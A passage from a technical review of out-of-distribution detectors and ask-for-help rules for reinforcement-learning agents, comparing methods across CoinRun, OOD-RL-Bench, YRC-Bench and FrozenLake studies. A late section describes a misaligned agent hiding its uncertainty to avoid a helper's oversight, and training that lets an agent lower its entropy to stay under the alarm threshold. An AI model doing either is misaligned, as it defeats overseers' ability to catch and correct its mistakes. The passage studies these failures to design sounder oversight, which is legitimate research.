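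With the ensembles, detection improved as the change grew. The version with the fixed random network achieved the best F1 score, 0.903, on the most distant landing pads. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are right and the share of unfamiliar states found. If half the states are unfamiliar, an alarm that always goes off scores 0.67, so 0.903 is good but less impressive than it may seem. The dropout version's scores varied widely and showed no clear relation to the size of the change. The gap between the ensemble's uncertainty in familiar and unfamiliar grids widened during training, whereas PEOC detected new levels best with its earliest snapshot.

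The score is the variance of the ten value estimates, so this result isn't evidence for policy entropy, although Haider and colleagues describe the method as using the entropy of the agent's predicted actions. The alarm threshold was also fairly loose. It was the average uncertainty on familiar states plus one standard deviation, which would flag about 16% of familiar states if the uncertainties were normally distributed.

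A later comparison favours ensembles less than its summary suggests. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in two simulated balancing tasks and corrupted the images in the game Pong. They tested the detectors only on changes that made the trained agent fail. They compared ensembles against dropout, which removes random units, and DropConnect, which removes random connections.

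The headline figures are the best of several trials. For a cart balancing a pole four times the normal length, the best trial gave the ensemble an AUROC of 0.993 and DropConnect 0.987. Over five trials, they averaged 0.883 and 0.880, with standard deviations of 0.064 and 0.089. On the swinging pendulum, dropout averaged between 0.61 and 0.68 and the ensemble between 0.57 and 0.60, but the two were tested on different changes. In Pong, the ensemble was better at detecting motion blur, scoring 0.910 against DropConnect's 0.707 at one blur strength, but DropConnect was ahead on four of the six noise settings. Ensembles gave more consistent results in most of these tests but didn't always detect more.

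### Predicting what happens next

A dynamics model can detect the polished floor. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and when the wheels slip, the robot ends up in a different state from the one predicted.

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) from Haider and colleagues has five networks. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every reading in the next state, then draws 200 next states from this distribution. The anomaly score is the squared error of the closest of these 1,000 predictions, so one good prediction is enough to count a step as familiar. The researchers also tried the mean, median and largest error, but the smallest worked best.

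Suppose the robot normally moves 10 centimetres per step, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, but moves only 6 centimetres on the polished floor. The closest of 1,000 predictions would typically be about 6.8 centimetres, an error of 0.8 centimetres. On the old floor, the closest prediction would usually be within a tenth of a millimetre of the actual distance.

The experiments used agents trained on four simulated control tasks, with 45 normal episodes to fit the detectors and five to set thresholds. Faults introduced at random times changed the mass of the agent's body, altered its actions or pushed it with an outside force. The table gives the AUROC for severe faults. The two rows for the dynamics ensemble use the same networks but different scores.

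| Detector | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours, states | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, states and actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Dynamics ensemble, variance | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Dynamics ensemble, prediction error (PEDM) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Cartpole is the clearest example of faults that detectors based on single states miss. The agent balanced its pole well enough to correct even severe faults, and it lost only 2% of its reward. It therefore stayed in familiar states, where density and distance scores remain low. PEDM still detected the faults, because each action had a different effect from the one it predicted. The agent was still coping, so whether this alarm is useful depends on its purpose.

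The variance of the ensemble's predictions was a much weaker score than their prediction error. Haider and colleagues suspect that the five networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states, which would keep the variance low. Prediction error avoids this problem because it compares the predictions with what actually happened.

On Cartpole with minor faults, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.27, much worse than guessing, while PEDM had 0.55. Each episode begins with a short phase in which the agent moves from its starting position to a stable one, where it stays. The states in this phase are rarer than those in the stable phase, so the density-based detectors scored the normal start as more suspicious than the slightly disturbed states later on. This matters for visitation counts because they also treat rare states as suspicious.

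Visitation counts would probably behave the same way. If the robot spends five seconds leaving its charging dock and ten minutes in corridors, the dock has far fewer visits, though it appears in every delivery. This difference need not affect an alarm that goes off only at very low counts. But it can lower AUROC, which falls whenever a familiar state is ranked as more unusual than an unfamiliar one, even if both have hundreds of visits. Matched-time testing would remove much of the problem.

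A dynamics model also needs the outcome of an action before it can detect a problem. It can't detect the flood until the robot has driven into it, unless earlier images already differ from the model's predictions. A count based on camera images can raise an alarm at the edge of the water. A dynamics model also can't detect a changed goal, such as when two people swap offices, if the robot's movements still have their usual effects.

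### Patterns over several steps

PEDM checks one transition at a time, which makes it weak at detecting changes that appear only across several. Suppose a distance sensor normally has errors of 3, −2, 1, −3 and 2 centimetres. If it starts to drift, the errors might be 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Each error is an ordinary size, but the order has changed. Nasvytis and colleagues simulate such noise as

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

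where Yₜ is the noise at step t, εₜ is a fresh random error, and φ sets how strongly the noise depends on its previous value. They kept the overall size of the noise constant, so a detector had to respond to its pattern.

Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each reading and computes many statistics, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by repeatedly splitting the training data at random thresholds and counting how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. Unusual points tend to need fewer. DEXTER averages the scores over all readings.

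The table gives results for Cartpole, where both detectors also had a version with a cumulative-sum alarm. The correlated noise affected the agent's observations. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of about 200 steps.

| Change | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Delay in steps, PEDM | Delay in steps, DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise becomes correlated | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 79 to 199 | 13 to 23 |
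| Minor faults | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 76 to 200 | 42 to 48 |
| Severe faults | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.71 | 1 to 3 | 50 to 200 |

DEXTER was the best detector in 17 of 18 tests with correlated noise in the observations, but PEDM was much better on severe faults and detected them almost immediately. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

The results in the middle row warrant some caution. DEXTER's average AUROC on Cartpole was 0.75 for minor faults, which hardly affect the agent, and 0.62 for severe ones. A detector that responds to the fault itself should do better when the fault is larger. Part of DEXTER's score may come from normal changes over an episode, since the test compares steps after the fault with steps before it. The published algorithm for the cumulative-sum alarm is also inconsistent, because it lets the running total fall below zero when setting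 the alarm limit but not when the alarm is in use. The total in use is therefore at least as high as the one used to set the limit, and often higher, so more than the intended 1% of normal episodes may trigger an alarm.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per reading with two. One is the average over the ten-step window. The other is the similarity of the latest value to the other nine:

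s · exp(−D/σ²)

where D is the sum of the nine squared differences, and s and σ are settings. Training on 45 episodes took about 2 seconds, against 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

They do not explain why these two statistics detect correlated noise, when neither measures correlation directly. The likely reason is that correlation changes the values of both. Let v be the variance of the noise, and suppose the underlying reading is steady. With independent noise, the squared difference between two values averages 2v, so D averages 18v. With φ = 0.95, values j steps apart have an average squared difference of 2v(1 − 0.95ʲ), and the nine terms in D add up to only about 4v, so the similarity rises. Correlated errors also cancel less in the window average, so its standard deviation grows from 0.32 to 0.92 times that of the noise.

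On correlated observation noise, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in six of twelve tests and tied in one. Aljaafari and colleagues write that it beat PEDM in all twelve, but their figures show PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 on four of the five types of severe fault in Reacher, while DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72. In Pusher, DEEDEE had the same AUROC for the minor and severe versions of three of the five faults (0.84 or 0.85), which again suggests that some of its score reflects the time step rather than the fault.

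### Nine kinds of anomaly in one environment

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in 2026, uses matched-time testing. The test agent learned to land a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, using eight readings, including position, speed and tilt, and four engine commands.

The researchers fitted eight detectors on 30 normal episodes. Seven use approaches described above: Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, an autoencoder, ensemble disagreement, PEDM, window statistics and a cumulative sum. The eighth, Lyapunov divergence, measures how fast the agent's path moves away from similar paths in normal episodes. For each anomaly, they ran 20 episodes of up to 500 steps and introduced the anomaly at step 166. A delay of 334 steps means the alarm never went off.

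| Anomaly | What changes | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in all readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | Values of some readings swap places in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
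| Observation delay | Readings come from up to ten steps earlier | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | The engine repeats an old command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Movements are too large only with the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |

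Averaged over all nine anomalies, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.874 and window statistics 0.839. Kernel density scored 0.730, ensemble disagreement 0.720, the autoencoder 0.705 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. Lyapunov divergence (0.539) and the cumulative sum (0.495) were close to guessing. Lyapunov divergence had appeared to work, but that result disappeared with matched-time testing.

PEDM had the best average AUROC but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average. This is probably because its threshold is the highest score on normal validation data. A single odd step can set this maximum, which tends to rise as engineers collect more data. Haider and colleagues found the same problem in HalfCheetah, where long episodes supplied more validation steps. Using the maximum as the threshold gave an F1 of 0.60 there, while using the average score gave 0.83. A percentile threshold,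 as described in the previous section, would be a sensible replacement, but its false-alarm rate would need checking.

For scaled dynamics, window statistics ranked steps almost as well as PEDM, with an AUROC of 0.899. They raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM, although the two alarms used different threshold rules. PEDM's AUROC rose with the strength of the fault, as it should, from 0.608 for the weakest version to 0.927 for the strongest.

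Neither policy entropy nor visitation counts is among the eight detectors. Kernel density is the closest to a count, and its results suggest where counts would help. It did well when readings moved outside their normal range. It did best of the eight on the stuck actuator, because the spacecraft soon reached unusual positions. Mittag and colleagues caution that detecting these positions doesn't identify the actuator as the cause. Delayed observations are harder to detect with counts, because every delayed state is one the agent has visited before.

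Kernel density also showed the start-phase problem in normal episodes. When the researchers labelled all steps after step 166 as abnormal without changing anything, its AUROC was 0.376. This means it usually rated later steps as more familiar than earlier ones, and state-visitation counts may well drift in the same direction.

These results cover one environment and one policy with only eight readings. Kernel density gets harder to use as the number of readings grows, so its good results may not carry over to a robot with a camera.

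### Do the methods answer the right question?

Tests on image classifiers haven't identified a single best detector either. In one comparison described earlier, three logit scores each came first on a different network, and DDU's advantage over entropy varied from one pair of datasets to another. OpenOOD, a standard set of tests for image classifiers, now includes larger datasets and foundation models, and Mittag and colleagues credit it with making results easier to reproduce. But its images come without actions or transitions, so a good result on OpenOOD is little evidence that a detector would notice a slipping wheel.

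Li and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied the example of the dog and the truck, argue that most of these detectors don't measure whether an input came from the training distribution. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes. Its uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between those classes, and distances between its features measure how unusual an input is in the respects that matter for that choice. They argue that larger models, ensembles and training on examples of outliers don't fix this problem, and that density models have other problems.

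The same argument applies to policies. A policy learns features that separate good actions from bad ones, so its entropy measures how hard it is to choose an action. Entropy is high at the junction because the choice is hard, even though the situation is familiar. It is low in the flood because the policy's features don't separate wax from water, a difference that isn't useful for choosing actions.

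Pearce and colleagues found that softmax scores often work on real images, which supports using entropy as a rough signal. This doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who accept that the scores can correlate with novelty but found that they missed most unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues pose a more direct challenge because they consider novelty itself the wrong target. If operators mainly want to know whether the robot will choose badly, they can ignore a new carpet, and a score based on the choice of action may suit them better than a perfect novelty detector. Even then, the flood remains a problem because the policy is both wrong and confident.

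Dynamics models partly avoid this objection because predicting movement requires features that affect movement, even if the policy ignores them. But if a model's training never included a slippery floor, nothing teaches it what one looks like, and it can detect the slip only afterwards. Detectors that use raw sensor readings don't depend on learned features, but they can treat every passer-by and change of light as new. Someone still has to decide which differences matter. Visitation counts require the same decision, but they make it explicit.

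### Choosing a detector

None of the six agent studies in this section tests policy entropy or visitation counts, so their rankings don't show which of the two works better on the same agent. Engineers could compare the two on their own agent using OOD-RL-Bench, where a new detector needs only one function that fits it to normal episodes and another that scores a new episode. Visitation counts can be implemented with these two functions alone. For entropy, engineers would also have to save the logits at each step and replace the benchmark's agent, which outputs Q-values, with one that outputs action probabilities.

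The table compares the detectors for a robot whose policy is already trained. The last two columns list typical strengths and weaknesses, which vary in detail with the inputs and features that engineers choose.

| Detector | What it needs | Work at each step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Action probabilities | Almost none | States where no action stands out | Confident mistakes, such as the flood |
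| Visitation count | Training states and a rule for which are alike | Usually one lookup | Rare or new states, often before the robot acts | Changed dynamics behind a familiar view |
| Mahalanobis distance | Average and covariance of training features | One small matrix calculation | Readings that no longer fit together | New states between groups of familiar ones |
| Nearest neighbours or kernel density | Stored training states | A search through the stored states | States far from any in training | Familiar states that arrive late or in a new order |
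| Autoencoder | A network trained on familiar inputs | One extra network run | Inputs that break learned patterns | New inputs that are easy to reconstruct |
| Deep SVDD | A network trained on familiar inputs | One extra network run | Inputs that the network maps far from its centre | Differences that the network learned to ignore |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several networks, or one with several outputs | One run per network, or one shared run | States where the training data allow different answers | Mistakes that all members share |
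| Monte Carlo dropout | One network trained with dropout | Often dozens of runs | The same as an ensemble, but less reliably in most tests | Mistakes that persist whichever units are off |
| Dynamics model | Recorded states, actions and next states | Five network runs and 1,000 sampled predictions for PEDM | Actions with unexpected effects | Changed goals, and patterns spread over many steps |
| Window statistics | Recorded sequences of readings | From two to hundreds of statistics per reading | Sensor noise, dropouts and drifting errors | Faults that depend on the action |

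## Using the alarm to ask for help

An alarm is useful only if the agent can do something better than carry on. It can stop, switch to a safe fallback, ask a helper for one action, or hand over control for the rest of the episode. The best choice depends on where the agent is and how soon help can arrive.

### Stopping, falling back and asking

Stopping is the simplest response, and it is safe at the edge of the flooded corridor, but it may not be safe elsewhere. A robot that stops in a lift doorway keeps the lift from moving, one that stops in front of a fire exit could trap people, and a drone has to land before it can stop.

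A rough calculation shows when the robot should stop. Suppose that 14% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example of an alarm based on counts, and that carrying on in a truly unfamiliar situation does 100 units of harm on average. Ignoring an alarm then does 14 units of harm on average. The robot should therefore stop in an empty corridor if stopping there does 1 unit of harm, but if stopping in front of the fire exit does 20, it should keep moving at least until it is past the exit.

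A fallback is a simple policy that engineers have already checked, such as backing up slowly and parking by the wall. It also needs to work in the unfamiliar situation. A fallback that estimates distance from wheel rotations, for example, may fail on a wet floor.

If an operator takes 20 seconds to answer a request for help, a robot running at ten steps per second will have taken 200 steps by then and may already be in danger. Plaut therefore argues that an agent should act cautiously until help arrives, by doing nothing or following a fallback. The experiments below leave out this delay because their helpers are programs that answer within the same step.

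One action from the operator may not be enough. If the operator turns the robot away from the water for a single step, the policy may turn it back on the next. Having the operator complete the rest of the delivery avoids this but takes more of their time. If each robot raises three alarms an hour, one operator can handle at most ten robots when each alarm takes two minutes, but only two when each takes ten.

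Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. For high-stakes work, Plaut responds that developers shouldn't deploy agents they can't at least partly supervise.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a compromise for driving agents that are still in training. Once the agent asks for help, the expert stays in control for a commitment period of several steps, and the agent then can't ask again until a cooldown period ends. The best setting was 5 steps for each period with one measure of uncertainty and 10 steps for each with another, so engineers probably have to tune the periods together with the alarm.

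### Return against ask-for-help percentage

An agent that always asks for help performs as well as its helper, so a high return alone doesn't show that it asks at the right times. Trinh and colleagues plot the average return against the ask-for-help percentage (AFHP), which is the share of time steps on which the agent asks and the helper decides. Varying the alarm threshold traces a curve. If one alarm's curve is higher than another's at the same AFHP, the first alarm earns a higher return with the same amount of help.

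For example, suppose the robot completes 60% of deliveries alone and an operator completes 90%. If the robot hands over a random share p of its deliveries from the start, and all deliveries take equally long, the completion rate is

0.6(1 − p) + 0.9p

which is a straight line. Handing over 20% of deliveries gives a completion rate of 66%. An alarm that reaches 78% with the same amount of help is choosing its moments well, while one that reaches 63% is worse than picking deliveries at random.

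Random requests for single actions can do much better than this straight line. Suppose a game character is about to jump over a coin, and during the ten steps before the jump, any one action from the helper would lead it to the coin instead. If the agent asks at random on 10% of steps, the chance that it asks at least once in those ten steps is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An agent that also asks for help on 10% of steps, but only after the jump, always asks too late. Random asking is therefore a harder baseline to beat than it may seem.

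The curve doesn't show which point to choose, because that depends on the price of help. Trinh and colleagues left this price out of the reward since it varies so much between applications. Danesh and colleagues include it by subtracting

α · R̄

from the reward on every step where the helper acts. R̄ is the helper's average reward per step, and α is a price between 0 and 1. If the helper earns 9 points in 90 steps, R̄ is 0.1. At α = 0.5, each step of help then costs 0.05 points, and 40 steps cost 2. At α = 1, an agent that leaves the whole task to the helper earns about zero. They measure the return at several prices and summarise it as the area under the resulting curve.

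### Asking for single actions in CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the CoinRun test with the moved coin. Trinh and colleagues used it to test whether asking for help could solve this problem. They trained one agent with PPO on the original levels and a second, the helper, on levels with the coin moved. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the helper chose the next action and then returned control. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and every other outcome earned 0.

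They ran each experiment on 1,000 seeds and compared five scores from the agent's action distribution:

- the entropy
- the maximum softmax probability
- the maximum logit
- the probability of the action that the agent sampled
- the logit of that action

The last two scores are partly random. If a policy moves forward with 96% probability and the alarm goes off whenever the sampled action's probability is below 10%, the agent asks for help on about 4% of steps, even if the state never changes.

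All five scores led to better results than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and there was no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had gone past the coin. This delay is often harmless in CoinRun, but with the same delay, the delivery robot would ask for help only once it was in the water.

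The wall may have been the first place where the agent's observations were unlike those in training. In training, the coin was at the wall and the level ended when the agent touched it, so the agent had rarely stood there with no coin present. A network could respond to this difference even if it had no feature for the coin.

All five scores did worse than asking for help at random with a fixed probability at each step. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in a level, when the helper can still guide the agent to the coin. They also tried Deep SVDD, the one-class model from the previous section. It did slightly better than the action scores when it used raw images, and about as well as random asking when it used the policy's last hidden layer. Even then, they found no link between its requests and the appearance of a coin.

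### What the policy may not represent

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies whose only decision was whether the agent or the helper should act. These policies trained on the levels with moved coins, so they show what is possible but aren't a practical solution. One received the raw image and the other the agent's hidden features.

| Input to the asking policy | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
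|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Agent's hidden features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

Both policies did far better than asking at random, and even did better than the helper playing alone. The policy with raw images had learned to ask when it could see the coin. The policy with hidden features asked near ledges instead. This was useful because many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so the helper could choose a better landing spot.

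Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's hidden features don't represent the coin. In training, the agent could earn the full reward by running right, so it had no need to recognise coins. If so, this is a case of feature collapse, and entropy, the energy score, Deep SVDD on hidden features and a visitation count that uses those features couldn't respond to the coin at any threshold.

The result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the hidden features contain no information about the coin. They might contain some that was harder for the asking policy to use than information about the ledges. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict from the hidden features whether a coin is in view. If it did no better on new levels than always guessing the more common answer, the information would very probably be missing.

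None of the help experiments in this section tested visitation counts. A count based on raw images could in principle detect the moved coin, but Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background. A coarse count would miss the coin, while a fine one would flag every new background. A count of coin positions would work, but only engineers who already knew the position mattered would think of using it. Those engineers could have moved the coin during training instead.

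### Handing over the rest of the episode

Plaut summarises a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From an Expert* (2026). The details here come from that summary because the paper was under submission and available only on request when Plaut wrote. In the new experiment, once the agent asks for help, the helper takes control for the rest of the episode. Plaut prefers this rule for high-stakes uses, where the helper should take over whenever uncertainty is substantial.

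The two best methods were asking for help when the maximum softmax probability fell below a threshold and asking with a constant probability on every step. Ensembles and Deep SVDD didn't beat a random baseline that handed over whole levels from the start. Plaut suggests that detectors designed for more obvious changes may not detect that a small yellow object has moved.

The two studies use "random asking" to mean different things, which makes their results seem to disagree. Asking for help with a constant chance at each step, the random baseline in the 2024 study, did well there and was one of the two best methods in the follow-up. The results do differ for maximum softmax probability, which did worse than constant-chance asking in the 2024 study but matched it in the follow-up.

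The handover rule could explain this difference. Under the 2024 rule, an agent that asks for help at the far wall gets one step of help, and its own policy may then send it back to the wall. It has to ask repeatedly, which raises its AFHP. Under the handover rule, a single request lets the helper walk all the way back to the coin, so a late request can still succeed. Maximum softmax probability could therefore do well without responding to the coin itself. The two studies also trained different agents, which may account for some of the difference.

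A constant chance per step works like a timer when control doesn't return to the agent. The chance that the agent has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

where q is the chance per step. With q = 0.5%, an agent that reaches the coin in 60 steps hands over in only 26% of such episodes. One that would otherwise stand at the wall until step 500 hands over in 92%. Most of the help therefore goes to episodes that have lasted too long, without any measurement of uncertainty.

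Plaut notes that this only works because running to the wall does no harm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a case where pursuing the wrong goal is harmful. An agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it can follow an expert that does so. In the test, the agent follows another player that visits the spheres in the wrong order, and it gets a large negative reward, although doing nothing would usually earn 0 or 1. A timer would let these losses build up before it went off, while stopping immediately would avoid most of them.

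The methods are also hard to tell apart in the follow-up because the plotted returns only run from about 8.2 to 9.6. If the coin is again worth 10 points, the agent reached it on more than 80% of levels even without help, probably because it ran into many coins on its way to the wall. Plaut describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best.

### YRC-Bench

CoinRun is only one game, so Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that yield and request control, and reported results on 19 environments. Three are small grid worlds, eleven are video games from the same collection as CoinRun, and five are tasks for a robot arm. At each step, an asking rule decides whether the agent or a helper acts. The helpers are policies trained on the test conditions or, for the robot arm, hand-written programs.

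The rule for when to ask for help has to be ready before the agent meets the helper or the test conditions, so the researchers chose its thresholds in a simulation. They trained a weaker version of the agent, let the normal agent act as its helper, and ran both on the training tasks. For the games and grid worlds, the weaker agent had half the usual training. For the robot arm, it learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. For each score, they tried thresholds at every tenth percentile and kept the one that worked best.

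The delivery robot's engineers could do the same by training a second policy for half as long, putting it in the familiar building, and letting the finished policy rescue it. The threshold with the best trade-off would be their first guess for the real robot and its human operator. But a half-trained policy makes mistakes all over the building, while the finished policy may make them only in the flood and with low entropy. The simulation could then give a threshold that looks sensible for a score that doesn't detect the flood at all.

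Danesh and colleagues found that replacing the simulation with tests under the real conditions made little difference in most environments, although CoinRun was one of two clear exceptions. This supports the method, but they needed to know roughly how well the agent performed under the test conditions to decide how weak to make the weaker agent. They also left out environments where they couldn't make the simulation match closely enough.

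No method was best in more than three environments, and the luckiest of 20 equally good methods would win about three by chance, so this result gives little reason to prefer any of them. Asking for help at random, with the probability chosen by simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

Scores based on logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, mainly in the video games and robot tasks. Deep SVDD may not have had a fair test, though, because Danesh and colleagues used a software library's default settings. Their preprint is also inconsistent about when the agent asks for help. In the main text, it asks when a state is far from the centre of the training data, but in the appendix, it asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the software followed the appendix and a high score meant an unfamiliar state, the agent asked for help in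 the most familiar states.

Replacing the whole asking rule could bring more improvement. When the researchers trained an asking policy directly on the test conditions, performance improved substantially in 10 environments. This suggests that even the best threshold on a single score is often too simple a rule. Asking policies that received the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that received only the agent's hidden features or outputs. This fits the CoinRun result, since a policy trained to act alone may not keep the information it needs to tell when to ask.

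### Asking a language model

The helper can also be a language model. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with PPO agents in FrozenLake, a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. When the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold, a language model receives a text description of the nearby squares, the position of the goal and the action the agent would have chosen, and then picks the next action. If the language model's answer isn't a valid action, the agent takes the action it would have chosen on its own.

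The method, called ASK, estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the policy 100 times per state. It adds the average entropy of these runs to their disagreement. By the decomposition in the previous section, this sum equals the entropy of the average prediction. The alarm therefore can't distinguish a familiar junction from an unfamiliar state, even though the method computes the two terms separately.

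On new maps the same size as the training maps, ASK brought no real gain. The agent alone reached the goal on 93% of 6 by 6 maps, 86% of 7 by 7 maps and 79% of 8 by 8 maps, and the best results with ASK were 93%, 87% and 79%. On the 8 by 8 maps, the agent consulted a 32-billion-parameter language model on 43% of steps, but the model essentially never changed the action. A 3-billion-parameter model changed more actions, and success fell to 71%.

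In the transfer tests, an agent trained on 8 by 8 maps had to cross smaller ones. The table shows the share of maps on which it reached the goal, alone and with help from language models of different sizes.

| Map | Agent alone | 1.5 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 by 5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
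| 6 by 6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

In every one of these tests, the agent consulted the language model on 100% of steps, so an agent that always asked would have done exactly the same. The results show that a large language model with a good description of a small map can often guide an agent across it. They don't show that uncertainty identified the right moments to ask, although Monteiro and colleagues present the 0.95 as a benefit of asking selectively.

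They report that language models fail when controlling the agent alone, but this comparison covers the larger maps, not the small ones in the transfer tests. It is also puzzling that success was close to zero on the test maps but reached 60% to 80% on some evaluation maps, even though the maps differ only in the positions of the holes.

The researchers set the thresholds with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. For each language model and map size, it tried ten values between 0.10 and 1.20 nats on the evaluation maps, with the test maps kept out of the tuning. This is reasonable practice, but it gives ASK an advantage that YRC-Bench rules out, because the tuning used new maps and the real helper.

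The thresholds used in the transfer tests are less clear. The agent with the 32-billion-parameter model never asked for help and never reached the goal on the 7 by 7 evaluation maps, but on test maps of the same size it asked on every step and succeeded on 58% of them. A single fixed threshold is unlikely to produce such a large change.

The tuned thresholds also depended on the helper. On same-size maps they averaged 0.48 for the largest language model and 1.08 for the model with 14 billion parameters, whose advice was less reliable. A threshold that maximises return therefore reflects the quality of the help as well as the agent's uncertainty, and engineers should retune it if they change the helper.

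*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, 2026) found a similar dependence in continuous-control tasks, where agents learned with help from a competent but imperfect controller. Each method worked best on one type of task and failed predictably on others. When the controller already performed about as well as reinforcement learning could without it, no method that consulted the controller during a task outperformed it within a million training steps.

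### Guarantees for agents that ask

Some mistakes are permanent, so an agent can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. Plaut illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. Without further information, the agent can't tell which is which before it chooses.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mentor can solve this problem if the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks the mentor for help when the current state is unlike any it has seen. Over time, the average gap between its reward and the mentor's shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. If the number of requests were the square root of the number of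 steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in its first million (0.1%).

This rule for asking is closer to a visitation count or a nearest-neighbour distance than to entropy. The proof assumes that the agent can measure similarity between states perfectly, which Plaut acknowledges is unrealistic. If a flooded corridor scores as similar to a dry one, the agent won't ask for help in the flooded one, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

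Plaut also describes work with Liaw on agents that have no mentor. On each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which always earns zero reward. At first it follows the policy only in states close to its training, then gradually tries it further away to learn where it fails while limiting the loss from each mistake. The result assumes that reward changes gradually as states become less familiar, with no sudden drops. It also assumes that abstaining is harmless, so it doesn't cover the robot in front of the fire exit.

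*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) analyses a theoretical agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its epistemic uncertainty makes pursuing reward risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't cause any given simply describable event before a mentor has. The agent can't run on a real computer, and the paper leaves practical approximations to future work.

### An agent that would not ask

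One objection to all of these methods is that they rely on the agent's cooperation. An agent with harmful aims might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, because a helper would stop it from achieving those aims. Plaut accepts that this is probably true of a misaligned agent, but replies that asking for help is meant to be part of the training that gives an agent its aims, not a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment. If designers make the agent uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask for help, because asking helps it learn what that objective is.

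This reply limits what asking for help is supposed to achieve, and it depends on whether training can produce that kind of uncertainty. The CoinRun agent is a discouraging example because its training was equally consistent with reaching the coin and reaching the wall, yet it headed for the wall and rarely asked for help when it came to a coin. Ordinary PPO training didn't make it uncertain about its objective in any way the alarm could detect.

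An agent can also stop asking for help without having harmful aims. If designers keep training it and penalize each request, it can raise its reward by making its action probabilities more extreme, which keeps its entropy below the threshold. The CoinRun, YRC-Bench and FrozenLake experiments avoid this problem because the agent's policy doesn't change once the alarm is in place.

A visitation count is harder for the agent to influence if separate software computes it from raw sensor readings, because the agent can then change the count only by going somewhere else. A count based on the policy's hidden features loses much of this protection, because further training can change those features.

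## Applying the signals to language-model agents

The agents discussed so far chose from a short list of actions or set a few continuous controls, but an agent built on a language model writes its actions as text. Suppose the robot's building also has such an assistant, which reads staff emails and sends the robot on deliveries by writing commands (tool calls) to the robot's software. The model writes each call one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it outputs one logit for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains tens of thousands of tokens, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities.

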